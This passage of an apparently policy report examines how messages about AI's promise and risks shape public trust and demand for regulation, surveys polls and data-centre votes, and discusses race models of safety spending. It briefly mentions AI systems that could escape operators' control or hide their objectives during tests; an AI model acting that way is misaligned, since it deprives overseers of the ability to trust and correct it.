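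The progress version produced more trust in AI than the risk version, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, but only when the article described the chatbot plainly. The difference almost vanished when the article also called the chatbot precise and objective, or warm and empathetic. Averaged over all the articles, the difference was about 0.14 points. The abstract reports the gain in trust but omits that it depended on how the article described the chatbot.

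In the other experiment, 868 people read either a progress story or a risk story about AI and labour shortages, then talked to a chatbot about a different subject. Which story they read had no significant direct effect on their trust in the chatbot. Those who read the progress story were less afraid, which raised trust by about 0.05 points.

Silva Luna and colleagues didn't include a control group that read neither story, so they can't tell whether progress stories build trust or risk stories reduce it. They also didn't ask about regulation, and someone who trusts a chatbot's medical answers may still want the government to test the next model.

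### Tests by groups with a cause

Advocacy groups and the firms that advise them also test messages. They know a lot about what people respond to, but they are looking for messages that serve their own goals, so their results are weaker evidence about the other side's messages.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises advocates on communication, ran the largest of these projects. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on data from 8,255 people, including 7,867 in three survey experiments and the rest in a pilot survey, interviews and focus groups. Most of the messages defined AI, explained how it can reproduce society's biases or called for it to serve the public interest, and none resembled a developer's promise of economic growth and medical cures.

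The Institute concludes that people who see AI as innovation find it harder to think critically about its harms. This may be true, but the researchers studied how people already think and didn't test whether an innovation message would change their thinking.

FrameWorks Institute researchers told people that AI is a computer process for finding patterns in data and is not aware or conscious as humans are. In interviews and focus groups, participants who had feared that AI might take over society seemed reassured. The Institute recommends this definition partly for that reason, since it regards such fears as a misconception and wants people to concentrate on bias. The finding is relevant to catastrophic risk in a way the Institute did not intend.

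But an AI system doesn't need to be conscious to escape its operators' control. A calm definition without promises may therefore lower concern about catastrophe more easily than an advertisement about curing cancer. The evidence is thin, from 36 people in focus groups and 100 in short interviews, but a proper experiment would be easy to run.

In July and August 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious tested an openly optimistic script about AI on groups of conservative and liberal men and women. It used dial tests, in which people record their reactions as they listen. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the script did badly. Participants didn't believe its claims about health, long life, food production and the economy, and they didn't see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

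Engagious ran these tests to find a persuasive case for safety rules, so it had little reason to write the strongest case against them. It also gives no sample size. The results for the safety script, which the firm was trying to improve, are more useful. Participants supported six proposed policies, including federal testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. When Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the July break-in at Hugging Face, participants found catastrophic risk much more plausible. Most of them had not heard of the incident.

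Some conservative men also raised the AI race argument, worrying that China would not restrain itself if the United States did. Most of them favoured a binding international agreement, a different remedy from the one lobbyists usually propose when they cite the same worry.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that has opposed preemption of state AI laws, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans. It concentrated on five Republican-leaning states and Michigan, which it chose for their coming elections or their approach to regulating AI. Its report, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found majority support for strong regulation. The survey measured existing opinion, so it can't show how people would respond to an optimistic campaign.

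Hope can also help the case for regulation, because people can be optimistic about solving a problem without being optimistic about the product that causes it. In a test with 1,200 Americans, researchers compared fearful, hopeful and other versions of a message about existential risk. The fearful version raised people's sense of the risk the most, but the hopeful one raised support for regulation the most, partly by convincing people that regulation would work.

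### Choosing between safety and innovation

Most of these surveys let people support both innovation and regulation without choosing between them. A legislator may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, forced that choice on 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025.

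They used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. One proposal might put safety first, leave enforcement to companies and apply in one country, while the other might put innovation first, leave enforcement to government and apply internationally. Each feature appears alongside every combination of the others, so the researchers can average over thousands of choices to measure how much that feature attracts people, which they couldn't tell from a single choice.

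Safety mattered more than any other feature of the proposals. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first (about 56 percent against 44 percent). Preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong.

Before choosing, everyone read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or war. They still preferred safety in all three areas. This is some evidence that the opportunity message doesn't prevail when people also hear about the risks, although no group read only about the benefits.

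The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. Respondents in China also leaned toward safety, but the result was not statistically significant. The preference did not vary with left-right ideology. People with high incomes, university-level education and professional or managerial jobs still preferred safety, but less strongly than others did. Since legislators and their advisers mostly come from that group, they may find the opportunity argument more attractive than their voters do.

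A gap of 12 points is still far from unanimity, and the experiment leaves out much of what makes the real choice hard. "Safety" and "innovation" were general aims, with no estimate of how much a rule would reduce growth or how many accidents it would prevent. The three areas did not include engineered pandemics or loss of control. The proposals also didn't mention that a rival country might pull ahead, so we can't infer from the result how people would respond to the race argument.

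Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw AI as a high risk supported AI regulation in general more, but trust in technology companies had no significant connection with support. These are only correlations, but they suggest why reassuring messages may have little effect, since people who come to like or trust a developer may still be just as worried about what AI could do.

### Do voluntary promises weaken demand for laws?

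A company that wants to avoid regulation can address that worry by promising to make its products safe. The public is not firmly against self-regulation. In the conjoint experiment, people had no clear preference between government and company control of AI in the workplace, though Brazilians slightly preferred companies.

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested whether voluntary action by companies weakens support for government regulation in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). Their experiments were about pollution and other environmental problems. When companies adopted fairly modest voluntary programmes, voters, activists and government officials all became less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

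If the same is true of AI, a joint agreement such as the White House Accord would reduce demand for laws more than a single developer's safety framework would. The result for officials is especially important because it means voluntary commitments could delay or prevent a law even if voters' opinions don't change.

It is rational to want fewer laws if a voluntary programme solves the problem. But a modest programme may also satisfy people who would want more if they understood how little it required. This risk is greater for frontier AI than for many kinds of pollution, because neighbours and inspectors can measure what comes out of a factory, while few people outside a developer can tell whether its tests would catch a dangerous model.

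It is too early to say how the Accord has affected public opinion. Members of Congress proposed strong safety bills in the two months after it, so it did not end demand for legislation. They might have gone further without the Accord, or the incidents of 2026 might have outweighed any reassurance it gave.

The environmental experiments suggest that a company trying to prevent regulation might do better by talking about safety than about opportunity. A promise of careful testing seems to make a law less necessary because it addresses people's reasons for wanting one, which a promise of cures does not. Confirming this would require an experiment that compares the two kinds of message about AI, and nobody has run one.

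### From a single message to a campaign

The effects of a single message probably fade quickly. Battiston and colleagues contacted 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no difference in demand for intervention between readers of different speeches. A follow-up of that size could easily miss a difference of 2.6 points, but it would probably have detected one of 6.7, so the effect of the pessimistic speech seems to have worn off too. An American presidential election and the collapse of the German government happened in the meantime.

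A real campaign repeats its message for months, which might make the effect last but might also provoke opponents to respond with warnings. The balanced speech increased support for intervention compared with reading nothing, even though half of it was optimistic. If opponents answer an optimistic campaign with warnings, the public could therefore end up wanting more regulation than if the industry had stayed silent. However, the balanced speech also promised to protect workers, which may have contributed to the increase.

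Warnings appear to affect support for regulation more than optimistic messages do, but the difference is uncertain. In the environmental experiment, the two effects were similar in size. In the three-country experiment, the pessimistic speech had more than twice the effect of the optimistic one, but a rough calculation suggests that this difference is only borderline statistically significant. Because 64 percent of the control group wanted intervention, support had more room to fall than to rise, so a lack of room to fall can't explain the optimistic speech's smaller effect.

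A simpler explanation is that a warning gives people a reason to want a rule, while a promised benefit gives them a reason to oppose one only if the rule would get in the way. The optimistic texts mostly didn't claim that rules would do so. They said AI would save energy, create jobs or improve health care, but not that a testing law would delay a cure or let China take the lead. The vow not to let "misplaced fears" stop technology came closest to making that argument.

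The experiments therefore test the weakest version of the opportunity frame. Developers and investors rely heavily on the cost-of-delay and race arguments when they oppose a bill. Either argument could have a larger effect than a cheerful description of AI, or a smaller one if people notice who is making it.

None of the experiments attributed its optimistic message to a named AI company. Brodeur and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the source was a scientist or a journalist, but neither was selling the product. Readers might discount a promise from OpenAI because of its commercial interest, or give it extra weight because the company knows what its models can do. Researchers could test this by attributing the same argument against a safety bill to OpenAI for some people and to a politician or a doctor for others.

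## Has the promise of prosperity earned AI companies public trust?

Outside experiments, Americans have heard promises and warnings about AI together for years while trying it for themselves. In surveys, more of them expect harm from AI than expect good, and about three in four have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### What Americans think of AI

Poll results depend heavily on wording, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked different questions. All five recruited participants at random, which makes them more reliable than online polls that anyone can join.

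| Survey, 2026 | Adults | What it asked | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Whether more AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives | 55% | 34% |
| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | What impact AI will have on the United States over ten years | 39% | 18% |
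| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society (strongest answers only) | 17% | 2% |

Quinnipiac probably found more optimists because it didn't offer a middle answer. Pew and Gallup did, and 37 percent of Pew's respondents and 52 percent of Gallup's chose it.

In Pew's surveys, which go back furthest, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in November 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026, though Pew changed the wording slightly in between. Most of the rise came after December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, when the figure was still 38 percent. It reached 52 percent the following summer and has hardly changed since. Pew Research Center (2026) lists 50 percent for June 2025. Concern has risen despite the industry's promises, though it might have risen further without them.

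### Do people trust the companies?

Someone can trust a chatbot's answers without trusting the company that makes it, or distrust both and still expect to benefit. Survey questions about "AI" in general don't distinguish between these attitudes.

Gallup and Bentley University have the best series on trust in companies, which asks Americans how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. According to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly*, 21 percent trusted them "a lot" or "some" in 2023 and 31 percent in May 2025, but only 3 percent chose "a lot". Gallup (2026) found that trust then fell. The share who thought AI did more harm than good dropped from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent. Young adults are the most distrustful. In Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), 79 percent of people aged 18 to 29 didn't trust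 businesses to use AI.

Part of the recent fall may have little to do with AI. In the same 2026 survey, Gallup found that 61 percent of Americans saw businesses as a positive force in people's lives, down from 65 percent a year earlier. The July break-in at Hugging Face can't explain the fall, because the survey ended in May. The survey's question about AI also covers any business that uses it, from a bank to a frontier developer.

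Results are even worse for questions about AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 24 percent of adults had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 percent had none. Anthropic, itself an AI company, surveyed 51,993 Americans and found that only 15 percent trusted AI companies to govern their own products, according to a Chinese-language report, 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026).

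Developers who warn about danger don't seem to earn more trust than other developers. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) describes a CNBC Generation Lab survey of Americans aged 18 to 34. More than three in four didn't trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, while roughly 70 percent distrusted Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. Amodei has warned of catastrophe more insistently than either. But the gap in distrust is small, and some respondents may have known little about him.

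### Trust in the technology and hopes for it

People trust AI for some purposes and not others. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 49 percent at least somewhat agreed that generative AI can produce reliable content, but only 22 percent thought it could make the right decisions without human supervision.

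Eom and colleagues also found that people saw a greater risk from AI to society than to themselves. About 49 percent chose one of the two highest ratings for the risk to society, but only 24 percent did so for the risk to themselves. For benefits, both figures were around 25 percent.

*What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a small study by the research group Second Raven, asked 500 adults whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, 62 percent saw more benefits, compared with 31 percent of those who had also considered society. This helps explain how someone can find ChatGPT useful at work and give a pollster a negative answer about AI without contradicting herself.

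YouGov (2026), however, found Americans split on how AI would affect their own lives, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that more people expected AI to affect them negatively than positively.

Most Americans believe one of the industry's main promises, that AI will help medicine, but this has not led them to trust AI companies. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 57 percent expected AI to help medical research, while only 19 percent expected it to be good for the economy. When Anthropic asked people to pick their three greatest hopes for AI from a list of 17, 48 percent chose curing diseases, more than chose any other option.

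### More hope abroad

In many other countries the public is more enthusiastic. Ipsos (2026), in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled.

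Wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful of it, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). Within the United States, however, heavy users are less worried. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 percent of them expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, income and other characteristics. So using AI doesn't seem to cause the worry in rich countries.

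The same few developers make much the same promises everywhere, which suggests that people's reactions depend on their circumstances. People in a fast-growing economy may have seen earlier technologies raise their incomes, while an American office worker has a good salary to lose. This explanation is only a guess, since the surveys show that countries differ but not why.

Governments, too, seem able to gain public trust on AI without presenting it as an opportunity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. People's general opinions of the three powers probably influenced their answers.

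### Why do Americans distrust the industry?

One explanation is that workers fear the same change that companies promise will benefit investors. If AI can do an employee's job for a fraction of the salary, the employer keeps the savings. In Annenberg's spring survey, 41 percent of employed Americans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, and job loss was the most common fear in Anthropic's large survey, at 64 percent. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, can picture "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate.

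People can accept that AI will bring growth and still fear for jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to make the economy grow but not to increase employment. Telling them that growth will be even faster doesn't address that worry.

Anthropic's own research suggests that the promise of prosperity might even make people more worried. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's staff with the public. It found that 91 percent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. More than half of staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected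 higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

The surveys show only a correlation, and none asked whether people distrust the companies because of what those companies tell investors. If the link is causal, a developer who convinced the public that its forecasts were right would also convince many people that unemployment was coming.

People may also distrust AI companies because they expect the benefits to go to others. In a survey by the communications firm Edelman, summarised by ASIS International, 54 percent of low-income workers felt that AI would leave them behind, compared with 31 percent of high-income workers. In Britain and the United States, more than 65 percent of low-income workers felt this way. TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* describes a poll for the Economist in which Americans expected high earners and technology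 giants to gain and low-paid workers to lose. The difference by income fits this explanation well, but nobody has tested whether dividing the gains more fairly would make people trust the companies more.

People may also reject the promise of prosperity because they distrust the companies making it. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll that asked 2,980 people whom they trusted to do what was best for society when developing data centres. Seventy-one percent didn't trust big technology companies at all, and 59 percent didn't trust the national government at all. This explains why a developer's promise might fail, but not where the distrust came from. Disappointment with social media is a plausible source, as is a wider distrust of institutions, which the figure for government suggests.

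The last explanation is that people can see AI's local costs, such as higher power bills. This explains opposition to data centres much better than it explains distrust of AI. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* compares answers to the same questions in spring and summer 2026. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42 to 39 percent, which is not a statistically significant change. If local costs were the main reason people disliked AI, their view of AI should have worsened as well.

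### Data centres on the ballot

Companies promise that data centres will bring towns investment, construction work and tax revenue. Clark and Halsey (2026) report that developers are converting closed paper mills and aluminium smelters, but that residents are sceptical even in struggling towns. In their December 2025 poll of 2,000 registered voters, over 60 percent opposed having an AI data centre nearby.

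A month earlier, a poll of 1,000 people by Harvard and MIT researchers had found 40 percent in favour of local data centres and 32 percent against, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). The polling firm YouGov supplied the participants for both polls, so differences in wording and answer options more likely explain the gap than a sudden change in opinion. Polls that repeat a question are a better guide to the trend. Annenberg's is one, and another, by Embold Research, found that opposition among registered voters rose from 52 percent in December 2025 to 70 percent in May 2026 (Techstrong.it's *Data center opposition is rising quickly*).

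The pollsters disagree about why people oppose data centres. Embold's results point to electricity costs. In the Harvard and MIT poll, about two-thirds of people expected a data centre to raise local electricity prices, but worries about quality of life were twice as important in explaining whether they supported one. Bove (2026) reports in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* that only 8 percent of opponents live near a data centre, so most are not reacting to noise or bills from one nearby. They may fear that one is coming, or be using the issue to object to AI or the companies behind it. But hostility to AI can't fully explain the opposition, since 60 percent of heavy AI users in Annenberg's summer survey opposed local data centres, compared with 64 percent of non-users.

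The industry responded with advertising. At the end of August, Build American AI, Leading the Future's advocacy arm, launched a campaign for data centres in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. Wilkins (2026), in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*, puts the budget in the millions of dollars. The group argued that driving investment away would mean losing "good-paying jobs", weakening communities and undermining America's ability to lead. Donald Trump was blunter, accusing towns that blocked data centres of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

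On 3 November, the industry lost 40 of the 41 local measures on data centres that CNBC counted across ten states, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution as the opponents' main complaints. *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to restrict data centres.

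These results somewhat overstate national opposition, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Still, with 40 defeats out of 41, the promise of local prosperity almost always failed to win over voters. Nobody has published a measurement of the advertising's effect. The advertising began only two months before the vote, after most of the rise in opposition, and the losses might have been heavier without it.

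The votes are also weak evidence of how much AI mattered in the rest of the election. In a national New York Times/Siena poll cited in Transformer's *Was this the AI election?* (2026), fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres as their top issue. In exit polls, 56 percent called AI data centres a "major" factor in their vote for Congress, Mathis reports. The two results are compatible, since a voter can have several major concerns but only one top issue. A person could vote against a data centre on the local measure and choose a member of Congress mainly because of inflation.

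### What executives said afterwards

The Wall Street Journal interviewed several executives at a technology conference held on election day and the day after. *OpenAI, Meta Float Post-Midterm PR Strategy* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile but detailed account, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the company must "do a better job of really communicating" why data centres can benefit communities. Brockman compared data centres to the sugar beet factory near his childhood home, which smelled terrible but created many jobs. He also said that OpenAI was paying for free school lunches in Georgia. He spoke of "death becoming a choice" and predicted significant progress on curing diseases within 12 to 18 months.

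Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, was more conciliatory. She said Meta understood the political headwinds and responded to communities' concerns, and that support for data centres "has to be bipartisan". Shultz considers both executives condescending for implying that voters had failed to understand a good thing.

The evidence gives Brockman's diagnosis little support. When Annenberg considered how much people had heard about AI together with how much they had used it, only use was associated with a less negative outlook. Even the heaviest users, who presumably know best what AI can do for them, opposed data centres. Embold found people more favourable to data centres that generate much of their own power from renewable sources on site. This suggests companies would do better to change the benefits and burdens a data centre brings to a town than to improve the advertisement. The school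 lunches are a small change of this kind, but they do nothing about electricity, water or noise.

Some politicians changed their positions faster than the executives did. On 11 November, the Republican senator Josh Hawley announced his support for a nationwide moratorium on data centres.

### What kind of rules do people want?

Large majorities want stricter regulation of AI itself, not only of data centres. In Annenberg's spring survey, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The summer figure was 68 percent, not a statistically significant change, despite the surge of anger over data centres. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 76 percent said the government was doing too little about AI and 78 percent said the same about data centres. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found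 that 66 percent wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and only 12 percent wanted less.

"Regulation" could mean anything from labels on deepfakes to a ban on dangerous models. Answers to more specific questions show that people's concerns extend to catastrophe. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The poll followed a wave of news about rogue AI agents, which may have raised both figures. Respondents also weren't told how much development would slow, and people accept a drawback more readily when they don't know how large it is.

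In late September, the polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half wanted it to prioritise promoting innovation, and slightly fewer competing with China, as Ortutay and Sanders report. The race argument therefore appeals less to the public than to politicians. However, "human control" is a broad phrase that could mean preventing a model from escaping its developer or having a person check a loan decision.

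People worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting by itself. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous agents. In Anthropic's survey, crime, surveillance and terrorism also worried people more often than AI acting on its own. A politician who speaks only about rogue AI therefore addresses the less common fear. People with either fear could support a law against catastrophic risk, because an uncontrolled model or a terrorist with an engineered virus might kill millions.

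Support for frontier safety rules is broad, but it puts little pressure on legislators. A town's voters can stop a data centre directly, but state legislatures and Congress set the rules for frontier models, and few people choose their representatives based on AI policy. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still rank it below inflation and the economy. Voters also have no obvious party to support on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans.

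Distrust of AI companies has not led the public to trust government instead. Navigator Research found that Americans trust independent experts outside government and the industry more than any other group to regulate AI. This favours laws that rely on outside auditors, as two of the three serious proposals in Congress do.

It isn't clear how much of the demand for regulation comes from distrust of AI companies. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call distrust of big technology companies a key predictor of wanting regulation, but Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study found no significant connection between the two. Many people who like AI also want more oversight. Seventy-three percent of daily AI users told Agsten and Bruine de Bruin that the government was doing too little to regulate it. Even among the few people in Annenberg's spring survey who expected AI's impact to be "very positive",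 43 percent agreed. A company that won the public's trust might therefore still face strong demand for safety laws.

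## Does the prospect of profit make firms invest more or less in safety?

Few of the frontier safety laws that the public says it wants have passed, so a model's safety still depends mostly on how much money, computing power and time its developer chooses to spend on it. The prospect of profit can increase or reduce that spending. A developer has reason to hurry if only the winner of a race will profit, but it has reason to be careful if it will profit anyway as long as nothing terrible happens.

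### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

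A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but if it is too careful the other team can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The team behind has two options:

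- It can stay behind. The leader's AI then works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the team behind.
- It can overtake, by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its own AI then works with about that probability, which is worth about s − D.

The rival gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − D is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader therefore chooses s = D/e, the most safety it can have without tempting its rival to overtake. If D is larger than e, the leader can choose total safety.

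With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses s = 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If e is 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The two cases differ only in how the teams feel about losing.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, because the leader's margin over the next team tends to shrink. If e = 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, the formulas give an average risk of 70 percent for two teams and 85 percent for five. Knowing teams' capabilities can also add to the danger, since two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, run a risk of only 55 percent.

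The size of the prize has no effect in this model, because Armstrong and colleagues set the value of success at 1. The outcome depends instead on e, which is how much worse it is to lose than to win. The opportunity message could affect safety by changing e, though this is an inference from the model and not one of its results. If executives and investors hear that the first company to reach superintelligence will take nearly all the gains, second place looks worse and e rises. A credible promise to share the gains would lower e.

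*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the same kind of model to one such promise, a commitment by developers to give away much of any enormous profit. The promise can reduce the pressure to race only if rivals believe it. A binding contract might persuade them, but the public wealth fund that OpenAI described as an early and exploratory idea probably wouldn't.

### How much does the size of the prize matter?

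Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, explicitly includes a commercial prize in his model. Three identical developers each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable, while safety research gets a fixed 5 percent. A catastrophe caused by any one of them ruins them all. If they survive, each keeps the value of its ordinary business, and one also wins the prize. Developers that finish earlier are more likely to win.

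The table shows what happens when the prize makes up a smaller or larger part of everything the developers stand to gain.

| Prize as a share of the total value at stake | Computing power each developer spends on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 95% | 81% |

In this model, the prospect of profit has opposite effects depending on who will receive it. Each developer has a reason to slow down and survive because its ordinary business is valuable, but the prize also gives it a reason to speed up. If the three developers could agree on a pace that maximised their joint value, they would spend almost nothing on capability research for a while. The period that takes 18 months in the race would take 69 months, and the risk would fall to 6 percent.

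Gan took the 75 percent risk from the AI Futures Project and calls his numbers illustrative. He also chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the developers would spend 50 percent on research, which meant the prize was bound to look important. The contest for the prize explains 65 percent of the gap between racing and coordinating in the main case, but about 44 percent when he starts from a risk of 25 percent. Most of the rest comes from each developer ignoring the harm its speed could do to the others.

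His model also suggests that developers can offset part of the benefit of safety spending by moving even more computing power into capability research. If every developer raised the safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to only about 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common pace, the risk would be about 4 percent.

These are all deductions about perfectly rational companies. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysing the choices of 338 participants who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which paid more and moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90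 percent depending on the group.

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people facing a maximum of 90 percent did not play more safely than people facing 60 percent. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. But in the fullest versions of the analysis, a rival's unsafe choice raised a player's odds of choosing unsafely in the next round by more than 80 percent. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

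The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result. The players also risked a setback for themselves, not a disaster for everybody. Still, the result fits the theory that a developer pays more attention to its position in the race than to the size of the danger.

### What rewards a careful developer?

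Companies have reasons to be safe that the race models mostly leave out. Customers don't want a model that leaks their data or deletes their files. A scandal can ruin a brand, and a court can award damages. A bad accident can also lead to strict laws, so a company that wants to avoid regulation may spend money on safety for that reason alone.

Staff can also push for safety, because frontier researchers are scarce and can easily find another job. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share filing that morale could suffer and employees could leave if they come to feel that the company isn't living up to the safety mission many of them joined for.

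But most of these forces reward the kinds of safety that outsiders can see. A bank can tell whether a chatbot gives its customers wrong answers, but it can hardly tell whether the next model would help someone build a biological weapon or would hide its objectives during a test. A developer can therefore gain a reputation for being careful without paying for all the safety work that being careful requires. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 role-playing games about the future of AI, in which participants played governments and technology companies. The companies generally stressed safety when they talked to governments, but often gave it a low priority internally. This finding comes from the recollections of three people who ran the games, and players may have acted out what they already believed about technology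 companies.

Safety can also cost a developer revenue directly. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, that would be roughly $1 billion. Anthropic would have lost some of that revenue if it had enforced its policies better.

Competition weakens a company's incentive to invest in safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that when one company cuts safety spending to move faster, its rivals fall in the ranking, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. In the worst case, the cuts continue until even the winner barely benefits.

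As Jones argued, a company also doesn't bear all the harm from a catastrophe it causes, and liability can't fully correct this. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion faces a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the harm would be $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $100 billion. Even if a court took everything the company had, its expected loss would be only $20 billion. The company would refuse to spend $50 billion to prevent the accident, although prevention would be worth twice that much to society.

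This gap is much smaller for ordinary harms. A company can afford to compensate a customer whose files its model deleted, so the prospect of profit gives it a decent reason to prevent such deletions. The profit motive is therefore least reliable for preventing the most serious dangers.

### What do developers spend?

The question would be easier to settle if developers published what they spend on safety. They disclose very little, and what they do disclose is hard to compare. A team that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests might count as safety staff at one company and product staff at another. Some work also fits both categories, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

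Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. This phrase could mean 10 percent or 40 percent. The 5 percent safety share in Gan's model is an assumption, not a measurement of any company.

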